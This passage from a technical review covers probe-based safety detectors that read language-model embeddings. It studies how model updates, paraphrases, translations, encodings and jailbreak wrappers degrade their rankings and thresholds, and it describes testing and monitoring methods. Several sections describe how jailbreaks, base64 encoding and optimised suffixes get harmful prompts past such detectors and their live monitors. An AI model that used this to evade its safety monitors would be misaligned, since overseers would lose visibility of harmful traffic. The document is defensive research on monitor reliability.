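| Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.0 | 0.743 → 0.697 | 0.979 → 0.975 |
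| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 0.738 → 0.365 | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The first row is the update that raised the false-positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The 17.4 is an average of ratios over many random splits, so it differs slightly from the ratio of those two rates.)

In the normal model, the first and last updates in the table act much like adding a constant to every score. If the spread of the scores stayed the same, the rates in the first row imply that harmless prompts moved up by about 1.3 standard deviations and harmful ones by about 1.1. In the last row, both classes moved down by about one standard deviation.

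This is the reverse of the silent failure that Sahoo and colleagues describe, because the detectors keep their ranking but lose their operating point. Retesting AUROC alone would not reveal this failure. None of the 18 cells meets either of Duan's criteria for a failed detector, an AUROC loss of at least 0.05 or a final AUROC below 0.70.

When a detector fails closed, it flags too many safe prompts, and users would complain. After the first update in the table, a detector at a nearby layer flagged 48% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 5%. Failing open is more dangerous because the detector misses harmful prompts and the failure is harder to notice. The detector in the last row missed 26% of harmful prompts before the update and 64% after it. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, the share of traffic this detector flags would fall from about 1.07% to 0.09%, which a team could mistake for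 a welcome drop in false alarms.

Only one of the 18 cells failed open, which is too few to estimate how often this happens. The update in that cell also changed how the model encodes word positions and how much earlier text it can use, so the new weights may not be the only cause.

A shift in the mean score does not fully explain how an update changes the false-positive rate, because the update can also change the spread of the scores. Shire and Kim fixed their test in advance for 63 cells. In 57 of them, the changes in the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores together reproduced the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5. The change in the mean alone did so in 46. In the 22 cells where the rate moved noticeably, the mean and standard deviation together met that standard in 17, and the mean alone in 9.

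A looser threshold helps somewhat. Raising the target from 1% to 5% reduced the number of cells that failed closed or open from eleven to six. But the five cells that no longer failed had been close to the cut-off at 1%, and their rates still rose by 56% to 83%.

### Which updates move the scores most

Eight of Shire and Kim's ten fail-closed cells come from a first group of updates, most of which turn a base model into its instruction-tuned version. In a second group, where almost all the updates start from models that are already instruction-tuned, only three of nine cells failed. Shire and Kim warn against attributing the difference to the kind of update, because the detectors in the first group read plain prompts, while most in the second read prompts in the model's chat format.

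Still, the second group contains four late training steps, in which the developers of OLMo-2 and Tulu-3 refined models they had already fine-tuned. In these steps, the false-positive rate changed by a factor of only 0.78 to 1.06. Two anonymous papers, both under peer review, report a similar pattern, according to Shire and Kim's summaries. *Fighting the Drift* follows frozen detectors through the training stages of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B and finds that most of their disadvantage compared with refitted detectors appears after the first stage, supervised fine-tuning. *The Base Case* uses OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B with a threshold set for 5% false positives, and finds that rankings stay stable while the threshold drifts, and that updates to an already fine-tuned model move the threshold less than updates to a base model.

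The content of the training data matters too. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and on two safety datasets. Averaged over layers, the false-positive rate's deviation from its target, measured on a log scale, was 5 to 7 times as large after safety training as after general training. At the worst layer, the rate reached 21 times its target with PKU-SafeRLHF, the safety dataset that does not overlap with the test prompts, compared with 1.6 times with Alpaca.

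Errors were larger after 25 training steps than after 100 or 400, so a developer cannot assume that a brief fine-tune is harmless. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact ratios could change with another seed. Safety training may be the worst case for a safety detector because it changes how the model represents harmful requests, which is what the detector measures.

### How real drift compares with the simulation

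Sahoo and colleagues list the size of the drift in real updates as their first "critical unknown." Shire and Kim partly answered this for one model by measuring how far their fine-tunes moved the average embedding of harmless prompts at one layer. In units of each coordinate's standard deviation, the shift had a length of 16 to 59 over 4,096 coordinates, or 0.25 to 0.92 standard deviations for a typical coordinate.

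A brief real fine-tune can move embeddings about as far as the simulated noise at σ = 0.02, which is at least 0.6 standard deviations per coordinate. But the movement Shire and Kim measured is common to all the harmless prompts, while the simulated noise is different for each one, so the simulated shared shift is a closer comparison. At its strongest, it moves a typical coordinate by roughly 0.15 standard deviations, or 0.36 if the embeddings cluster as tightly as those in David and colleagues' study. Sahoo and colleagues report that this shift reduced AUROC to about 0.5. The real shifts were mostly larger, but at the layers Shire and Kim selected, even the worst fine-tune lowered AUROC by only 0.047.

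The direction of the real shifts explains why some had more effect than others. The cosine of the angle between the shift and the detector's weights is 1 for a worst-case perturbation and averages 0.012 for a random direction in 4,096 dimensions. It was 0.035 to 0.059 for the safety fine-tunes, three to five times the random average, and at most 0.003 for Alpaca. All of these values are much closer to random than to worst case. But the safety shifts were so large that even this slight alignment changed the threshold's false-positive rate.

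Tsatsos measured the angle between the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts in each of four base models and the corresponding direction in its successors. The four largest angles, 30° to 35°, came from distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written reasoning. The frozen detectors' AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.010 for these four successors. It changed by +0.027 and +0.006 for two successors with angles of only 17°, so the angle did not predict the effect. Sahoo and colleagues report that the simulated rotation nearly halved AUROC, although it turned every direction by at most 13.5°.

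As with typing errors, much of the movement may lie in directions that hardly affect the ranking. Other directions in the distilled models turned by similar angles, so the change was not specific to the safety direction. However, Shire and Kim note that, at the default threshold, Tsatsos's detectors flagged more harmless but alarming prompts after distillation.

These comparisons cover open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, and none includes a production system. They also provide little evidence on the other half of Sahoo and colleagues' claim, because their main results do not include mean confidence before and after an update.

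### When the prompts change instead of the model

A detector can also fail because users write differently, even if the backbone stays the same. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their detector is a classifier built from decision trees that computes a score from the model's attention weights, which determine how strongly each token draws on others. They trained it on ordinary harmful and harmless prompts, then tested it on rewritten prompts and on WildJailbreak, a collection that includes disguised attacks.

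F1 in the table combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that are correct. The last column uses a new threshold chosen on labelled prompts of the new kind.

| Test prompts | AUROC | ECE | F1, old threshold | F1, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| same kind as in training | 0.985 | 0.045 | 0.925 | 0.937 |
| paraphrases | 0.858 | 0.203 | 0.734 | 0.769 |
| Chinese translations | 0.802 | 0.247 | 0.731 | 0.719 |
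| French translations | 0.778 | 0.232 | 0.688 | 0.749 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.850 | 0.366 | 0.559 | 0.664 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that calibration and thresholds fail before rankings do. Their calibration figures clearly support this, but the evidence on thresholds is more mixed. On WildJailbreak, F1 fell by 0.37 and AUROC by only 0.14, but on the translations both fell by about 0.2. F1 also depends on the proportion of harmful prompts. When they reweighted the data to equal proportions, a threshold from the training data scored 0.790 on WildJailbreak, close to the best possible 0.796. The stronger evidence comes from a threshold set on harmless prompts alone, as deployers often do. On WildJailbreak it caught 3% of harmful prompts, compared with 25% for a threshold set on WildJailbreak itself.

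Changing the inputs can also leave a detector unable to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones. When Luo and colleagues encoded all prompts, harmful and harmless, in base64 or a simple letter-substitution cipher, AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52, and four other models gave similar results. When they encoded only the harmful prompts, AUROC stayed at 0.85 to 0.89, but the detector was probably recognising the encoding, since a simple count of characters separated the two classes almost perfectly. A test that disguises only the harmful prompts can therefore make a detector look much more robust than it is.

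A detector that ranks harmful intent well can still fail to predict which attacks will succeed. Luo and colleagues took 100 harmful requests and wrapped each in a *jailbreak*, extra text meant to get the model to comply. Llama complied with 27 of the wrapped requests, compared with 5 of the plain ones. The AUROC for separating harmful from harmless requests fell from 0.936 to 0.803, which is still a useful ranking. But among the wrapped requests, the 27 that succeeded mostly scored *lower* than the 73 that failed, and the AUROC for predicting success was 0.22, far below chance.

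A filter based on this score, with a threshold intended for 5% false positives, blocked 42.5% of the failed attacks but only 14.8% of the successful ones, letting through 23 of 27. Its AUROC for harmful intent would not have shown this problem, because that metric gives equal weight to attacks that succeed and attacks the model would have refused anyway.

The value of 0.22 is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.34, and it depends on automated judgements of which answers were harmful. A second automated judge accepted only 14 of the 27 successes, but its labels gave the same AUROC. The reversal did not occur on Mistral, where the score was unrelated to success. Mistral complied with most of the requests even without a jailbreak.

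### When the detector itself changes

Some safety systems use a *guard model*, such as Meta's Llama Guard, which is a language model fine-tuned to classify text as safe or unsafe. Replacing the chat model does not change the guard model's input for a given prompt, although the answers it checks may change. Fine-tuning the guard model itself changes the classifier but not its input. The developer can undo that change by restoring the guard's old weights, but this remedy does not apply to a frozen detector because its weights have not changed.

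Fine-tuning can weaken a chat model's safety behaviour even when the new training data are harmless, as Qi and colleagues showed with datasets such as Alpaca. Guard models are also safety-trained language models, so they may be vulnerable in the same way, but that weakening would not be evidence about embedding drift. Shire and Kim kept the two problems separate by excluding successive Llama Guard releases from their main comparisons, because Meta had also changed the list of hazards the model recognises.

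A single update to a chat model can weaken both its refusals and a detector that reads its embeddings, but a test of one does not measure the other. *Frozen Input-Harm Probes under Compression*, another anonymous paper under review that Shire and Kim summarise, finds that a detector's AUROC can hold up after compression, but that this does not show that the compressed model still refuses harmful requests.

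### How close real updates come to chance

Duan's detectors of personal information are the closest documented cases. They also match the simulation well, because they too started at an AUROC of about 0.85. The three fine-tunes in the repair tests typically lowered their AUROC by 0.13 to 0.15, to about 0.71 to 0.73. In the normal model, that corresponds to a κ of about 1.5 to 1.7. The detectors lost much of their value but still performed well above chance.

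Individual cells may have fallen further. Of Duan's 1,680 fine-tuned cells, 231 ended below 0.70, and a few could have been near chance, since the paper does not give the lowest value. A fall to chance is less likely in the other studies. In the released updates that Shire and Kim tested, the largest loss at any layer was 0.157, which would bring a detector to chance only if it had started at about 0.66. The largest average loss in Bakker and Louizos's fine-tuning tests was 0.098.

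A detector's AUROC does fall to near chance when a developer replaces the backbone with an unrelated model. Bakker and Louizos moved ordinary detectors between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whose embeddings have the same number of coordinates. The detectors performed at chance, and averaged 0.64 in an additional safety test. Nothing in separate training makes two models use the same coordinate for the same purpose, so a detector's weights are close to arbitrary in the new model. Sahoo and colleagues' warning is justified for such a replacement, and a frozen detector should not go into service without retraining or a map between the two models. Updates to an existing model usually preserve enough of its coordinates for the detector to keep ranking prompts, but not always enough for its threshold to stay valid.

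## Testing a detector against perturbations before use

A perturbation test uses a frozen detector to score the same labelled prompts twice, once from their original embeddings and once from altered ones. It takes little compute, because the tester can run the backbone once, store the embeddings and alter copies of them. It is harder to tell whether a bad result comes from the detector or the test. The collapse that Sahoo and colleagues reported does not follow from their equations, and a few short controls would have narrowed down the cause.

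### Fixing the detector and the pass mark

Before the test, the tester saves everything that stays frozen: the prompt template, the layer, the rule that turns token vectors into one embedding, the stored means and standard deviations, the weights and the threshold. A difference in any of them can reverse the result. Shire and Kim tested the update from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with two detectors at the same layer. The false-positive rate rose to 2.3 times its old value for the detector that averages over the user's message, and halved for the one that reads only the last token of the formatted prompt.

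The stored embeddings need checksums, because a file with the wrong embeddings could make a working detector appear to have collapsed. Shire and Kim's working copy contained 15 damaged files. Eight were empty, one was cut short, and six held another file's contents. No published result used the damaged files.

The tester should also choose the pass mark in advance. Before the main run, Duan decided that a detector with a starting AUROC of at least 0.75 would fail if it lost 0.05 or ended below 0.70. Shire and Kim disclose that they settled on a doubling or halving of the false-positive rate only after seeing their first scores.

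A test that finds no drop in performance may have missed one. With 100 prompts in each class, the standard error of an AUROC of 0.85 is about 0.028, so a real loss of 0.05 could go unnoticed. In *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, a study of how quantisation changes internal vectors, Varshney (2026) recommends writing "no detected movement" in such cases. A claim that performance was preserved requires an equivalence test, in which the confidence interval for the change must lie entirely within a margin chosen beforehand.

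### Where the perturbation enters, and its size

A value of σ means little unless the tester says at which step the noise is added. The table shows noise with σ = 0.02 added to each of 896 coordinates at three different steps. The raw embedding's length of 100 is invented, and the other values are calculated.

| Where the noise enters | Length relative to the embedding | Angle | Size per coordinate, in standard deviations |
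|---|---|---|---|
| raw embedding of length 100 | 0.006 | 0.3° | at least 0.006 |
| after scaling to length 1 | 0.60 | 31° | at least 0.6 |
| after standardisation | at most 0.02 | at most 1.1° | 0.02 |

The last row fits the 1° in the abstract of Sahoo and colleagues' paper, but their equation describes the second row.

A test report should therefore give the perturbation's total length relative to the embedding, the angle, and the size in standardised units. The tester should measure the angle on the altered embeddings after any rescaling instead of inferring it from σ. The report should also include the noise ratio κ, because it measures the disturbance in the score itself.

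### Five changes to compare

A detector can withstand one kind of change to its input embedding and fail under another of the same magnitude. Similarly, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Perturbations Propagate* that six kinds of text corruption left different patterns in a model's outputs and internal vectors, and that no single measure captured them all. Five changes to the embedding cover most of the possibilities for a detector.

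*Isotropic noise* is the easiest to generate, and it is especially hard on detectors that rely on narrow directions.

*Noise shaped like the embeddings* varies most in the directions in which the embeddings vary most. To make it, the tester subtracts the embeddings of two random prompts of the same class, divides by √2 and multiplies by a constant c. Before the multiplication, the scaled difference has the same covariance as the embeddings within that class. The noise therefore adds c within-class standard deviations to the score, and κ equals c for every detector. If isotropic noise of the same length lowers AUROC much further, the detector depends on directions in which the embeddings vary little. Noise shaped like the embeddings is closer than isotropic noise to the rounding errors that Khatri measured.

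A *shared shift* needs many random directions, because any single one may happen to miss the detector's weights or hit them.

The *worst-case perturbation* can be computed directly from the effective weights u. The tester should apply it once in the same direction for all prompts, which changes the rates at the threshold, and once in opposite directions for the two classes. Before rescaling, no other perturbation of the same length can lower AUROC more than applying it in opposite directions does.

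*Measured differences* come from running the same prompts through two real versions of a backbone and subtracting the old embeddings from the new ones. The average difference is a shift shared by all prompts, and the remainder is specific to each prompt. The tester can add each part to the old embeddings separately to see which one degrades the detector. To check whether the shared shift is unusually well aligned with the detector's weights, the tester can compare it with many random directions, as Shire and Kim did with 10,000 for each detector.

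Estimated directions contain sampling noise. Varshney estimated the direction between harmful and harmless prompts in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and in a 4-bit version of it, and the cosine between the two directions was 0.965. Directions estimated from two halves of the same prompts, both run through the 4-bit model, had a higher average cosine of 0.980, with a standard deviation of 0.005, so the 4-bit direction had moved by more than its sampling noise. This noise has to be measured in the changed model because quantisation can make the estimate noisier as well as move the direction.

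### Repeating the test

The result of a single run depends on several sources of chance, and each needs its own repetitions. Repeating the test with new random draws measures how much the result depends on the noise or the direction, while retraining on new samples measures how much it depends on the particular detector. Duan trained five detectors per setting, each on a different 85% of the training prompts, and tested them all on the same held-out prompts. He also repeated one safety fine-tune with three seeds, and the median change in AUROC differed by up to 0.024 between them. That is about half of his 0.05 limit, so one fine-tune is not enough to decide a result near the limit.

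The threshold adds more variation. When it is set for a 1% false-positive rate on 1,000 harmless prompts, it depends on roughly the ten highest scores. At a fixed threshold, the false-positive rate measured on 1,000 new prompts also has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. Shire and Kim therefore randomly divided their harmless prompts 1,000 times into one part for setting the threshold and another for testing it. For the update with the largest rise, the increase averaged 17-fold across the divisions, and the middle 95% of results ranged from 10-fold to 33-fold.

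### Reading the results together

AUROC, the operating point, mean confidence and calibration error can change independently, so a test report should give all four for each perturbation. Varshney constructed a shift that left AUROC unchanged but lowered accuracy at the old threshold from 0.735 to 0.550. Weakening the signal relative to the noise instead lowered AUROC by up to 0.13. A new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but only 17% to 37% of that lost to the weaker signal.

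Varshney recommends regressing the new scores on the old ones to tell these cases apart. The tester should do this separately for harmful and harmless prompts, because a change that moves the two classes in opposite directions is easy to miss otherwise. A shared shift changes only the intercept. Shrunken scores give a slope below 1. Independent noise leaves the slope at 1 and scatters the points around the line. The standard deviation of that scatter divided by the within-class standard deviation of the old scores measures κ directly.

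### Controls that expose a faulty test

| Control | Expected result | Faults it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| perturbation of size zero, run through all the test code | every score the same as before | different preprocessing for altered embeddings, prompts out of order, wrong file |
| shared shift without rescaling | same AUROC, and every score moved by the same amount | a separate draw for each prompt, AUROC computed from decisions |
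| shuffled labels | AUROC of 0.5, give or take 0.03 with 1,000 prompts per class | errors in the AUROC code, preparation that depends on the labels |
| noise of several sizes | AUROC close to the value predicted from κ | noise larger than stated, scores far from normal |

The last control also works on published results, because a reader can calculate κ from two AUROC values. If A₀ is the AUROC without noise and A₁ the AUROC with it, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, the normal model gives

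κ = √[(Φ⁻¹(A₀) / Φ⁻¹(A₁))² − 1]

κ grows in proportion to the noise level σ, so its value at one noise level predicts the AUROC at every other. The collapse that Sahoo and colleagues reported does not match this prediction.

Shire and Kim built several such controls into their study. They simulated an attack by adding the same vector to every embedding, in a pipeline without rescaling, and required AUROC to change by no more than 10⁻¹². When the vector had size zero, the program had to reproduce the true-positive and false-positive rates from an earlier analysis or stop. Both controls passed.

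They also tested the step that attaches a LoRA correction to a model. Before training, the correction is zero, so attaching it should change nothing. They decided in advance to report no fine-tuning results unless the embeddings matched the original model's to within 0.0001 at every layer, and the match was exact at all 17 layers they tested. This rules out the attachment step as a cause of later differences.

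For their hardware control, they ran the same model on two types of graphics processor, with the same tolerance of 0.0001. The control failed because the embeddings matched exactly at only one of 17 layers and differed elsewhere by up to 0.156. Yet AUROC changed by at most 0.00002, and the false-positive rate by at most 0.3%. They still recomputed the affected embeddings on one type of processor, as their rule required, and no conclusion changed. A tolerance on embeddings can be much stricter than the detector needs, so it helps to set a tolerance on the detector's scores too.

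To repair a detector, Duan fitted maps from new embeddings back to old ones. As controls, he tried two deliberately wrong versions, one that paired each new embedding with the old embedding of a different prompt and one that used a random rotation. Both left the detector worse than no repair, so the success of the real maps depended on correct pairs. A test with measured differences needs such controls as well.

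Random rotations can also show that a test can detect failure, but one rotation is not enough. In Varshney's data, the means of harmful and harmless prompts differ by 0.8 to 1.6 within-class standard deviations in a typical coordinate. If the embeddings varied equally in all directions, a detector could easily have an AUROC of 0.75 or 0.25 after one random rotation of its inputs, and only the average over many rotations would be close to 0.5.

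### A worked test

The detector in this example is invented, but a developer can compute the same quantities from a saved detector and labelled prompts. It uses 896 coordinates from embeddings of length 1. Its effective weights u are its weights divided by the stored standard deviations. Their squares add up to 8,100, so their length ‖u‖ is 90. The mean score is 1.1 for harmful prompts and −1.1 for harmless ones, with a standard deviation τ of 1.5 within each class. The separation d′ is 2.2/1.5, or 1.47, and the AUROC is 0.85.

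Isotropic noise with σ = 0.02 adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 × 90 = 1.8 to the score, so κ is 1.8/1.5 = 1.2. The predicted AUROC is

Φ(1.47 / √(2 × (1 + 1.2²))) = Φ(0.66) = 0.75

Within a class, the embeddings have a typical standard deviation of 0.025 per coordinate. Noise of the same length but shaped like the embeddings therefore has κ = 0.02/0.025 = 0.8. The table gives the predictions without rescaling, for a threshold set at 1% false positives.

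| Perturbation | Total length | Angle | AUROC | False-positive rate | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0° | 0.85 | 1% | 19% |
| isotropic noise | 0.60 | 31° | 0.75 | 6.8% | 29% |
| noise shaped like the embeddings | 0.60 | about 31° | 0.79 | 3.5% | 25% |
| shared shift, typical random direction | 0.60 | 31° | 0.85 | 13% or 0.02% | 63% or 2% |
| worst case, opposite for the two classes | 0.02 | 1.1° | 0.25 | 13% | 2% |

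The shared shift has two values because it can raise or lower the scores.

Rescaling the noisy embeddings to length 1 hardly affects the AUROC but changes the false-positive and true-positive rates. If the average embedding contributes 6 to the score (the quantity u·μ from earlier), rescaling after isotropic noise lowers every score by 0.85 and shrinks the spread. This lowers the predicted false-positive rate from 6.8% to 1.9% and the predicted true-positive rate from 29% to 13%. At the usual probability threshold of 0.5, accuracy falls from 77% to 67% while mean confidence rises from 0.77 to 0.80. The calibration error is therefore at least about 0.14.

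Suppose the first run, on 1,000 prompts per class, gives an AUROC of 0.50. The predicted value is 0.75, with a sampling error of only about 0.011, so something is wrong. The tester reruns the code with σ = 0 and again gets 0.50. The scores are the original 2,000 numbers in a different order, because the code reordered the prompts but not their labels. After the tester fixes this, σ = 0 gives 0.85 and σ = 0.02 gives 0.74, close to the prediction.

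The detector fails Duan's limit of 0.05 at this noise level. It would have passed Shire and Kim's criterion, since its false-positive rate did not quite double, and its mean confidence improved. The largest batch-size effect that Khatri measured was 1.3% of the embedding's length. If that error were isotropic, κ would be 0.03 and AUROC would fall by about 0.0001. So the detector tolerates ordinary rounding errors, but not independent noise with σ = 0.02.

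### What a pass leaves open

A detector that passes a test with synthetic noise may still fail after an update. Sahoo and colleagues themselves warn that adding drift before rescaling may not reflect how real updates change embeddings. Fine-tuning moves embeddings largely by a common rule, so a detector that is highly resistant to independent noise could still have its threshold in the wrong place after the next release.

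An update can change more than the weights. In three of the updates that Shire and Kim studied, the new version came with a different prompt format or default system text, so the backbone received different input for the same user message. A tester could reproduce the effect of this change by perturbing stored embeddings only after measuring it from the new version.

Measured differences are the most realistic of the five changes, but they describe only the update that produced them. Shire and Kim tested two successive Mistral-7B updates, each with a detector trained on the version before it. The first update raised the false-positive rate and the second lowered it. A developer who had used the first update to prepare for the second would have expected the rate to rise.

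## Monitoring a detector in use

Perturbation tests cannot predict what the next release will do to a detector, so a team also has to check the detector in use. The checks it can run depend mainly on which prompts it has kept. With stored labelled prompts, it can measure whether the detector still ranks harmful text above harmless text. With stored harmless prompts alone, it can check whether the threshold still fits. Live traffic can show that something has changed, but usually not whether the detector has become worse.

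### Stored prompts with labels

After a backbone update, the team can run its old labelled prompts through the new backbone and the frozen detector. The old labels still hold, so this check measures AUROC, the operating point and the calibration error directly. The team should use the new release's prompt format and, if possible, run the check before switching users over.

The team can detect smaller losses by using more prompts. The table gives calculated standard errors for a detector with an AUROC of 0.85. The last column assumes the normal model and a drop caused by independent noise. Its values are smaller than those for a single AUROC because scoring the same prompts twice cancels part of the sampling error.

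| Prompts per class | Standard error of one AUROC | Standard error of a drop from 0.85 to 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| 400 | 0.014 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.006 |

With 100 prompts per class, a fall to 0.50 is unmistakable, at more than ten standard errors. A drop of 0.05 is only 2.5 standard errors, even when the same prompts are compared before and after, so it can't be detected reliably. With 400 prompts per class, the same drop is five standard errors.

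Measuring a low false-positive rate takes many more prompts. At a rate of 1%, 100 harmless prompts produce one false alarm on average, and a count of zero, one or two gives almost no information about whether the rate has changed. Suppose the team accepts a 5% risk of wrongly concluding that the rate has changed and wants to detect a real change nine times in ten. By the usual normal approximation, it needs about 1,400 harmless prompts to detect a doubling to 2%, 3,300 to detect a halving to 0.5%, and 4,900 to detect a rise to 1.5%. The true-positive rate is easier to measure because it is rarely so close to zero. About 230 harmful prompts are enough to detect a fall from 72% to 62%.

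Stored prompts can leak into the new model's training data and make the test unrepresentative. Shire and Kim removed every training example whose opening prompt matched a test item, then found other test items in later turns of the same conversations. By the end of the longest fine-tune on one safety dataset, the model had trained on 763 of them, including about 8% of the harmless prompts and 6% of the harmful ones used for evaluation. Their main comparison held after they removed these items. A team can search the training data for its stored prompts if it trains its own backbone, but usually not if it uses another company's model.

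A re-test also covers only the kinds of prompt in the store. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) prove in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* that two models can match on every measure of their predictions before deployment and still behave differently on new inputs.

When users begin to write differently, the team needs new labels. Labelling flagged prompts shows how many alarms are false, but finding missed attacks takes much more labelling. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 contains about ten harmful prompts, and a true-positive rate of 72% measured on ten prompts has a standard error of 14 percentage points. A second classifier that reads the text can reduce the work by selecting suspicious prompts for people to label, but the sample then omits any attack that both classifiers miss.

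### Stored harmless prompts

Developers who set a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate already have a set of harmless prompts and can store each prompt's score. After an update, they can compare each old score with the new one.

The correlation between old and new scores shows reordering that a histogram would not. In the normal model, independent noise with a ratio of κ leaves a correlation of 1/√(1 + κ²) within a class. That is 0.71 at κ = 1 and 0.06 at κ = 18, where a detector that started with an AUROC of 0.85 is almost at chance. A high correlation does not show that the threshold still fits, because adding a constant to every score leaves the correlation at 1. A low correlation is a reason to run the labelled prompts, but it does not prove that the ranking is worse, since two different orders can separate the classes equally well.

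To check the threshold, the team can count how many stored harmless prompts now score above it. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the count rests on about ten prompts. Shire and Kim propose an *estimated-rate check* that uses all 1,000 scores. It takes the mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ of the old scores, the mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁ of the new ones, and the threshold T. Assuming that both sets of scores are normal, it estimates by what factor the false-positive rate has changed:

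G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

G is the estimated rate after the update divided by the estimated rate before it. The check raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. Shire and Kim average G over five detectors trained on different samples, but a team with one detector can calculate it once.

The invented detector from the previous section gives harmless prompts a mean score of −1.1 with a standard deviation of 1.5, so its threshold for a 1% false positive rate is 2.39. If an update moves the mean to −0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.6, the threshold is 1.81 standard deviations above the mean, the estimated false positive rate is 3.5%, and G is 3.5. If the mean had moved by the same amount but the standard deviation had shrunk to 1.24, the estimated rate would have stayed at 1% and G would be 1. A team that tracked only the mean score would have raised an alarm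 in both cases.

Shire and Kim tested the check on 156 *layer cells*, each combining a detector at one layer of one updated model with one dataset. They called a cell damaged if its false-positive rate on separate harmless prompts had at least doubled or halved. About two thirds of the cells were damaged. The table compares five checks. The AUROC rule uses Duan's limits of a 0.05 loss or a final value below 0.70. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test checks for any difference between the distributions of old and new scores. Average thresholded confidence adapts Garg and colleagues' method to the detector's threshold.

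| Check | Damaged cells flagged | Undamaged cells cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 100% |
| average thresholded confidence | 47.9% | more than 89.8% |
| estimated rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| direct count above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| KS test | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The AUROC rule missed nearly everything because the detectors' rankings were mostly intact. The KS test, by contrast, is too sensitive. At the conventional 5% level, a comparison of 1,000 old and 1,000 new scores flags a shift of about 0.15 standard deviations. In the normal model, such a shift raises a 1% false-positive rate only to about 1.5%.

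When harmful updates are rare, a larger share of alarms are false. If one update in ten damaged the operating point and these percentages still held, about half of the estimated-rate check's alarms and about four in five of the KS test's alarms would be false.

The estimated rate did no better overall than counting. If the scores were exactly normal, an estimate from 1,000 scores at a rate of 1% would have a relative standard error of about 16%, compared with 31% for the count. But real scores depart from the normal shape, most importantly in the tail where the threshold lies. When Shire and Kim added the same vector to every embedding, the check still flagged 95% of the damaged cases but cleared only 57% of the others. A team may as well count if it has several thousand stored prompts, and use the estimate if it has fewer.

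The check's performance also varied between updates. It caught every damaged cell in both tests of the Mistral-7B update from base to instruct, but in the corresponding Qwen2.5-7B update it caught on average only 1 of about 3.2. After the update from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, it caught all 14 damaged cells but also raised an alarm for two of the three undamaged ones.

Both methods measure only harmless prompts. If an update lowers the scores of harmful prompts but not those of harmless ones, the false-positive rate stays at its target while the detector misses more attacks. A party that controls the update may also be able to evade label-free checks, which is one more reason to keep a private set of labelled harmful prompts.

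Comparing the embeddings without the detector is less informative. Shire and Kim calculated *linear CKA*, a measure from 0 to 1 of how closely the similarities between prompts match across two models. In the Llama-3 update, CKA was at least 0.993 at every layer, yet the false-positive rate at the selected layer more than tripled. In the Mistral update with the largest rise in false positives, CKA never fell below 0.918. CKA can stay high even when false positives rise because it averages over all directions in the embeddings, while the detector's score depends on only one.

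### Scores in live traffic

A team that watches live scores needs no stored prompts after the initial setup and can notice changes in what users write. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested such monitoring on two small text classifiers and two guard models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. All four read text directly, so the study covers changes in prompts but not changes in the backbone.

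The monitor keeps the last 100 or 200 scores and compares them with an equal number from the start of the stream. For every possible score, it calculates the share of each set at or below that score. The KS statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. If 30% of the early scores are below 0.1 but only 10% of the recent ones are, the statistic is at least 0.2. To set the alarm threshold, Leong ran 50 streams without any shift, recorded the largest statistic in each, and took the 97th percentile.

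Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, such as paraphrased harmful requests or public jailbreaks. In 86.8% of 800 runs, the monitor raised an alarm only after the change and raised none on a matching stream with no change. With a window of 100, the alarm came an average of 39.7 prompts after the change. The delay ranged from about 24 prompts for one classifier on public jailbreaks to 94 for Llama Guard on prompts that mixed languages. All the failures were false alarms, either before the change or on the unchanged stream, and no run missed the change entirely.

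These results show little about whether the monitor can detect a failing classifier. The new prompts were mostly harmful, so a classifier that works well gives them high scores, and those correct scores set off the monitor's alarm. Leong states that the benchmark measures constructed changes in the scores, not losses of accuracy. In one of the five conditions, the program cut long texts to their first 1,000 characters. This removed the harmful part of 200 of the 300 supposedly harmful texts, and the monitor detected the harmless text that had surrounded it.

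In a smaller test that came closer to a real failure, Leong used 22 prompts with added text optimised to make one of the small classifiers classify them as safe. The classifier gave most of them scores like those of harmless prompts, and its monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. A score monitor is weakest when an attack succeeds completely, because the scores then look normal.

Rare attacks are also hard to detect. In Leong's simulations, the KS monitor detected the change in 80% of streams only when at least 20% of the traffic came from the new source. A *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) monitor did so at 4%. It adds up each score's excess over the expected value, resets the total to zero if it goes negative, and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. This lets small excesses accumulate, but detection at 4% took about 930 prompts. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, even a change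 that affects every harmful prompt moves the distribution of live scores by at most 0.001, far too little to detect in a window of 100 scores.

A backbone update also changes the scores of harmless prompts, which a live monitor can detect more easily. In the normal model, raising every score by one standard deviation creates a gap of 0.38. A single test of 100 recent scores against a very large reference triggers at a gap of about 0.14, so it would easily detect this shift. But noise with κ = 1 creates a gap of only 0.08, because it widens the distribution without moving its centre. A window of 100 would usually miss it, even though false alarms rise fivefold.

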